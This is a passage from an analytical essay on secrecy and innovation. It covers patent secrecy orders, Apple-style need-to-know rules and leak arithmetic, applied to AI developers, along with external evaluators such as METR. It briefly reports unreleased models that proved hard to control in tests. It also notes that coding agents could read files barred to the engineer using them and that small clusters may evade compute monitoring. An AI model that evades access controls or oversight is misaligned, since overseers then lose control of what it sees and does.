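Groups that shared less tried more routes, which helps explain this result. They tried about 21 different routes with constant sharing, 28 with occasional sharing and 31 with none. People who could always see others' routes tended to copy a decent one early and stop exploring. Those who worked apart for a few rounds found different routes, and even the person in the lead improved after seeing them, because a worse route could still contain a good stretch.

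The benefit of taking breaks disappeared when the software let people save their best route and reload it. All three kinds of group then found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. This matters for software companies because their repositories let engineers return to any earlier version. The puzzle also left out most of the work of learning from a colleague. People can understand a route at a glance, but they may need days to understand another team's code. The results from Bernstein and colleagues therefore give some support to leaving teams alone while they form their first ideas, but the people in each group knew throughout that they were working on the same problem.

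### Inventions kept secret in wartime

The American government unintentionally ran a much larger test of secrecy during the Second World War. A law of July 1940 let the patent office order inventors to keep secret any invention whose disclosure might harm national defence. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, on inventions including radar, code-making and synthetic rubber. Inventors could not get a patent while an order lasted, and they risked two years in prison if they disobeyed it. Officials lifted nearly all the remaining orders together at the end of November 1945.

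Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the orders to study what happens when other inventors can't learn about new work. An order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on an invention from 1940, but hardly anything for one from 1945, when the war was almost over. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with other patents of the same year and type, and then checked whether the early ones, which had stayed secret longer, did worse. He needed the comparison across years because officials had picked the more important inventions, which later patents would have cited more often whether or not they had been kept secret.

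For inventors outside the government's own research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjustments. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work, but other inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

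Companies also changed what they worked on. Those that received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war, even in the late 1950s, and small companies without government research contracts reacted most. An order also kept a company from getting a patent and could stop it from selling the product, so lack of information may not be the reason for the change. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont contained about a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents, but almost none of those from secret patents.

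The orders apparently kept the technology out of public view. Gross followed new technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, their use in other patents and in books grew no faster than the use of new words from ordinary patents, and then it jumped. This is good evidence that the public did not learn about the inventions, but weaker evidence about spies, who would not have published what they found.

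These orders kept information from other companies, whereas Apple's rules keep it from colleagues. Gross found no effect on how often companies cited their own secret patents, so people who already knew about an invention seem to have kept building on it. An Apple team that has never heard of another team's work is in much the same position as an outside company was during the war, except that a manager above both teams knows about their work and can put them in touch.

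The government's research contractors are a better match for Apple. They could ask permission to share a secret invention, particularly with military suppliers, much as an Apple engineer can ask to have a colleague admitted to a project. Gross detected no loss of follow-on work on the contractors' inventions. Permission to share may have prevented a loss, but so may having the government as a customer, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

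### Barriers inside companies

There is less research on barriers within a single company, and much of it deals with how companies organise their laboratories rather than with secrecy. *Organizational change and the dynamics of innovation*, for example, suggests that when a company centralises its research, its inventors gradually start working with different people, and their inventions then draw on a wider range of technologies. Decentralising did not appear to have the opposite effect. Perhaps colleagues keep talking after a reorganisation separates them, whereas a secrecy rule would forbid those conversations. A wider range of technologies also doesn't necessarily mean faster work.

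A Japanese software developer described a rule closer to Apple's in an interview for *InnerSource Circumplex Model* (2025), a study of how developers share code across a company's internal boundaries. The developer's company often couldn't share code widely among its own employees until the official release, because the code involved details of unreleased products or other companies' intellectual property rights. After the release, most employees who needed the code went to its repository, and the developer's team watched for release dates so it wouldn't miss the chance. Apple's stated reasons for secrecy also mostly stop applying at launch, so it could in principle share its code internally then. The interview includes no figure for how much work colleagues duplicate while they wait.

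Stronger legal protection for secrets can also reduce innovation, according to *Trade Secrets* (2018), which examined American states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The doctrine lets an employer block a former employee from taking a job where he would inevitably use its secrets. Inventors in those states became less innovative by the study's measures. Part of the drop came from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, which makes inventors look less productive than they are. Inventors may also have had less reason to excel once it became harder to move to a better job. Neither explanation involves limits on what colleagues may tell each other, so the result is weak evidence about need-to-know rules.

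The closest theoretical work suggests that the effect of secrecy depends on who makes the decisions. Suppose ten engineers all recommend the same design to an executive. Their agreement is much stronger evidence if they worked separately than if they discussed the design, because after a discussion nine of them may be repeating the first one's opinion. But engineers who work separately also have less to go on, so each learns more slowly. In the model in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019), dividing people into groups that don't communicate can help an organisation whose success depends mostly on its executive's judgement, but it harms one that needs all its members to judge well. Apple under Steve Jobs, who followed each software team's progress himself, may have been near the first case, while a research laboratory where hundreds of people choose their own experiments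 is nearer the second.

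## Weighing secrecy against speed at an AI developer

An AI developer that restricts what its researchers know is betting that the restrictions will slow its rivals more than they slow its own work. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect. Apple's experience is useful where its secrets resemble an AI developer's, and simple calculations show which unknown numbers matter most.

### What carries over from Apple

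Apple can relax secrecy about a product after it launches. A training method has no launch date, so an AI developer has to choose its own dates for checking whether a secret is still worth keeping. A method that nobody else had in January may be in several published papers by December. A company that still restricts the method by then is slowing its own staff to protect something its rivals already have. Apple's list of who knows each secret is worth copying, provided somebody reviews it every few months and removes the secrets that no longer need protecting.

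Apple's locked rooms and access logs work best for secrets too large to memorize, so they should help protect model weights. They do little to protect a one-line equation, which a company can keep secret only by telling fewer people.

However, companies can keep small secrets. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that AI companies usually keep secret how much computation they use to train each model, for competitive reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's figures, so the true ones seem not to have leaked. But each figure is a single number, and a rival would want a method more, so this is only mild evidence that methods stay secret too.

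Secrecy does less harm where one team can use another's result without knowing how it was made. Apple managed this with the iPhone's address book. AI training has at least one similar boundary, between pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, where it then practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The reinforcement learning team needs the pretrained model but not necessarily the method behind it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning.

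His figures suggest that the later stage can improve a model substantially on its own. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The boundary between the stages therefore looks like a reasonable place to divide secrets, although Anthropic has not said that it divides them there.

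Methods used in the same stage interfere with each other. Suppose one team finds a better mix of training data, another finds a better formula for adjusting the model's numbers, and each improvement is worth as much as having 1.2 times the computing power. Together they should be worth 1.44 times. If the full run gives only 1.25, only someone who knows both methods can find out why. The teams behind the first AirPods seem to have had the same kind of problem when they combined their parts late in the project.

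Mistakes in training are also easy to miss. A training run with faulty data may finish normally and produce a slightly worse model, which only people who know how good the model should have been will notice. By contrast, any tester can see that a messaging app shows the wrong name when it cannot reach the contacts list. An AI developer can adopt Apple's practice of letting a few people run the complete build, but it probably needs more such people. Apple's substitute interface, SkankPhone, is a poor fit for AI development because testers learn little about a model's behaviour from a different model.

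A leaked secret can also do more damage at an AI developer than at Apple. Apple may lose a surprise, or a competitor may save some months of design work. A competitor that learns an AI developer's training method can make a better model with the chips it already has, and the less computation a strong model takes to train, the more groups can use a leaked method. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

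In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another commenter replied that the strongest models probably took more computation. If backslashN is right, a leaked method could endanger people who have no stake in its owner's sales. Apple can sue a former employee or a competitor, but an AI developer is unlikely to recover a method from a foreign intelligence service.

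### The chance of a leak

The numbers in this example are assumptions, because no AI developer has published how often its staff leak. Suppose each person who knows a secret leaks it in a given year with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. The chance that all *n* people keep it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one informed person in 2,000 leaks each year (*p* = 1/2000), the chance of a leak within a year is 39% when 1,000 people know the secret and 2.5% when 50 do. Over three years, these chances rise to 78% and 7%, so group size matters even more for a secret that has to last.

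Now suppose the company has ten secrets. If all 1,000 people know all ten, and a leaker reveals everything, the company loses an average of 3.9 secrets a year. If a separate group of 50 knows each secret, it loses an average of 0.25.

Most of that improvement comes from limiting what each leaker can reveal. The ten groups still contain 500 people, so the chance that at least one person leaks falls only from 39% to 22%. Anthropic relied on the same effect when it divided up its compute multipliers.

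Somebody still has to assemble the full training run. If 20 people know all ten secrets, and 30 other people know each secret, the average loss stays at 0.25 secrets a year. But the company has about a 1% chance each year of losing all ten through one of those 20 people.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the average yearly losses below show.

| Assumption changed | All 1,000 know all ten secrets | A separate 50 know each secret |
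|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0.25 |
| Each leaker reveals only one secret | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The 500 people in the ten groups leak ten times as often | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| An intruder also has a 2% yearly chance of copying all ten | 4.1 | 0.44 |

The comparison depends most on what a leaker reveals. An engineer who moves to a competitor may take only what is useful in the new job, as the engineers on Apple's car project allegedly did. In that case, dividing the secrets halves the losses instead of cutting them by a factor of 16.

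The people who have to know the secrets may also be the most likely to leak them. Rivals recruit specialists, and a specialist in training methods knows more of value than someone who works on the billing system. If the 500 specialists leak ten times as often, dividing the secrets still helps, but the company loses about two secrets a year.

Leaks may also not be independent of one another. A manager may leave for a rival and take half a team along, so leaks can cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes a leak-free year more likely than the formula predicts, but it makes a bad year worse.

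The assumptions fail more seriously with an outside intruder, who can copy the code however few people have heard about a method. If all ten methods are in one repository, a single stolen account may expose them all. In the example, even a 2% chance of such a break-in nearly doubles the expected losses of the company that divided its secrets. That company could reduce the risk only by separating the code too, or by protecting the repository better. An open codebase probably also makes a break-in more likely, since an intruder can use any of 1,000 accounts.

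### How much delay is worthwhile

Fewer leaks help a company only if they keep it further ahead. Suppose leaks would let rivals catch up by one month each year, and secrecy prevents this. The company normally makes 12 months of progress in a year. If secrecy slows its research by a fraction *s*, it loses 12*s* months of progress, so the two effects balance when 12*s* = 1. Secrecy therefore increases the company's lead only if it slows research by less than 1/12, or about 8%.

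If secrecy saves an AI developer one month over a year, it is worthwhile only if it slows research by less than about 8%, or 40 minutes of a researcher's eight-hour day. A company that slows its research by 5% loses 0.6 months, so it comes out slightly ahead. At 15%, it loses 1.8 months and would have done better without the secrecy. The limit falls to about 4% if secrecy saves only half a month, and rises to about 17% if it saves two.

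The 8% refers to lost progress, and researchers may lose a larger share of their time. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In that model, secrecy could waste nearly 15% of the researchers' labour before progress fell by 8%, because the company's chips would be as productive as before.

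That assumes secrecy wastes no computing power, but two teams that cannot see each other's results may both run the same experiment. If the company loses the same share of computing power as of labour, the limit goes back to 8%. Tadepalli took the exponents from an earlier model, and they were not chosen to study secrecy, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The model is more useful as a reminder that hidden results can waste computing power as well as labour.

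Neither Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest nor the reports on OpenAI's information tenting give a value for *s*. A developer could at least record how long its researchers wait for access and how often two teams turn out to have run the same experiment. If the waiting alone takes up most of the 40 minutes, the company can conclude that its rules are too strict without a better study.

### How long the lead is

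A month a year may be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on how quickly competitors would catch up anyway. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give one indication. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

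If a company with a three-month lead slowed its research by 8% for no benefit, it would lose about a month, or a third of its lead, in a year.

A change of one month is hard to detect in such data, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The other 29 days of the measured lead are the time that passed before Raschka did his calculation. So release dates can change the measured lead as much as the secrecy in the example does. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

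Other estimates differ. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks done after January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the private tests may measure the lead more accurately, although this analysis is older than Raschka's.

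All these figures compare closed models with open ones. A developer may care more about its lead over its closest competitor with a closed model, and that lead may be shorter.

The lead doesn't depend only on secrecy. A competitor can also catch up by making its own discoveries or by distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers, and internal secrecy stops neither. American companies have accused Chinese ones of relying on distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) disputes this, noting that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after the American companies had strengthened their defences. Kimi's maker credits the gains of the previous version, K3, to its own design changes. If competitors catch up mostly in these ways, secrecy may preserve much less than a month of the lead each year, and it can justify only a correspondingly small slowdown.

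According to Radar Digital, Kaplan said in December that Anthropic's training was efficient because of rapid algorithmic progress. McCandlish also credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, while calling computing power an important foundation. If methods matter more, competitors gain more by learning them, but the developer also loses more when secrecy slows its researchers, because they find fewer new methods. An AI developer therefore can't justify strict secrecy by the value of its methods alone.

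Faster progress likewise means that a month of lead, or a month lost to delays, may now represent more progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The limit stays at 8% because both sides of the calculation are in months, but a company that makes the wrong decision loses more progress. Radar Digital adds that measures of what the models can do have not sped up as much, so a month isn't necessarily worth seven times what it was.

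### Colleagues who can object

Colleagues who don't know about a model cannot notice that it is dangerous or object to training it further. This drawback of secrecy matters more at an AI developer than it did on the iPhone project, and the speed calculation leaves it out.

*Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) describes an Axios report that staff at the two companies have been arguing with executives over unreleased models that proved hard to control in tests. Some wanted training to stop completely, while others thought the models could be brought under control. They could argue about this because they knew about the models. Under a strict need-to-know rule, the argument might have been left to the people building the models, who have the most reason to want the work finished.

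The report relied on more than two dozen anonymous sources, so the public learned of the dispute through leaks. A company that tells fewer people will have fewer such leaks and probably fewer objections. The report does not show how many employees knew about the models or whether the executives changed any plans in response.

The formula for leaks also works for warnings. If each colleague who can see a project has a 1% chance of noticing a particular danger, 50 colleagues have about a 40% chance of catching it, and 500 have a 99% chance. The second figure is too high in practice, because 500 engineers with similar training may all overlook the same thing, and someone who notices a problem may keep quiet. Even so, cutting access from 500 people to 50 can remove much of the company's chance of finding a mistake.

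### Reviewers with wide access

A company can reply that a few chosen reviewers with wide access can replace hundreds of casual observers. If a specialist looking for dangers has a 30% chance of noticing the one in the example, three specialists would have a 66% chance of finding it. They would do better than 50 ordinary colleagues and add only three people who could leak.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore started giving outsiders employee-like access, beginning with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff got company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero's *Six évaluateurs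 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto what they publish.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

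Reviewers with this kind of access have found things the company had missed or judged differently. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that one of its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which would have been hard to catch from a summary of the survey.

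METR later disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point, whether the company's models had crossed its own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data.

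The public has to take much of this on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. That is much better than silent redaction, but other experts still can't check METR's reasoning.

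The reviews are also small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the October assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. A reviewer has to choose what to look at, whereas an engineer may come across a problem while fixing something else.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges would like something closer to the independence that the law requires of financial auditors. He wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the details, but the company still chooses its reviewers. METR has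 criticised Anthropic in public more than once, which partly answers his concerns, but this record does not show what would happen if METR wanted to stop a profitable project.

Developers can also disclose some secrets that would help the public more than competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in November. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he admitted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. A loss curve shows how good a company's models have become but not how to build them, so it is one of the less damaging secrets to disclose.

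### Three ways to organise access

An AI developer could let every engineer read all the code and experiment results. Researchers would find each other's failures quickly, and anyone could raise an alarm. The company would have to trust its staff and have excellent protection against intruders, since one stolen account could expose everything. It would also need an advantage that doesn't depend on secret methods, such as more chips, or researchers who find new methods faster than rivals can copy old ones. This design suits a small company better than one with thousands of employees. At the leak rate assumed earlier, a company of 100 people has a 5% chance of a leak in a year.

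The opposite design limits each researcher to the code and results that their task requires. It needs stable interfaces, quick approvals, and managers who know enough about every team to spot duplicated work. A researcher who spends half a day a week waiting for access loses a tenth of the working week. If everyone waited that long and had nothing else to do, the loss would exceed the 8% limit.

AI agents that write code and run experiments would need restrictions too, or an engineer could ask one to read files that the engineer isn't allowed to open. Those restrictions may slow research substantially. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though Tadepalli puts the share below half. On either estimate, keeping agents from seeing useful code could slow research more than keeping colleagues from discussing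 their work at lunch.

Between these extremes, a company can leave its ordinary code open and restrict access to only a few valuable secrets. Most engineers could still trace faults through other teams' code, but only people who need the details and results of perhaps ten important methods would see them. Suppose the restrictions slow only 200 of the company's 1,000 researchers, each by 20%. The average slowdown is 4%, or half the limit. The effect on the company's progress would probably be larger, because those 200 are likely to do the most important work.

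This mixed design fits the first two calculations best, but somebody has to recognise a valuable secret early. It often takes several experiments to show that a method is valuable, and by then dozens of colleagues may have seen the results. The company could keep promising results within a small group until it decides which to restrict, then share most of them. It also has to store the restricted methods in separate repositories, or an intruder could copy them along with everything else. If the list of secrets grows every year because nobody removes anything, the company will slowly end up with the fully divided design without having chosen it.

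The mixed design also needs reviewers who can see every restricted project and the full list of them, because reviewers can't ask to inspect a project they don't know exists. In its undated proposal *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That would be enough only if the internal teams can see the whole list.
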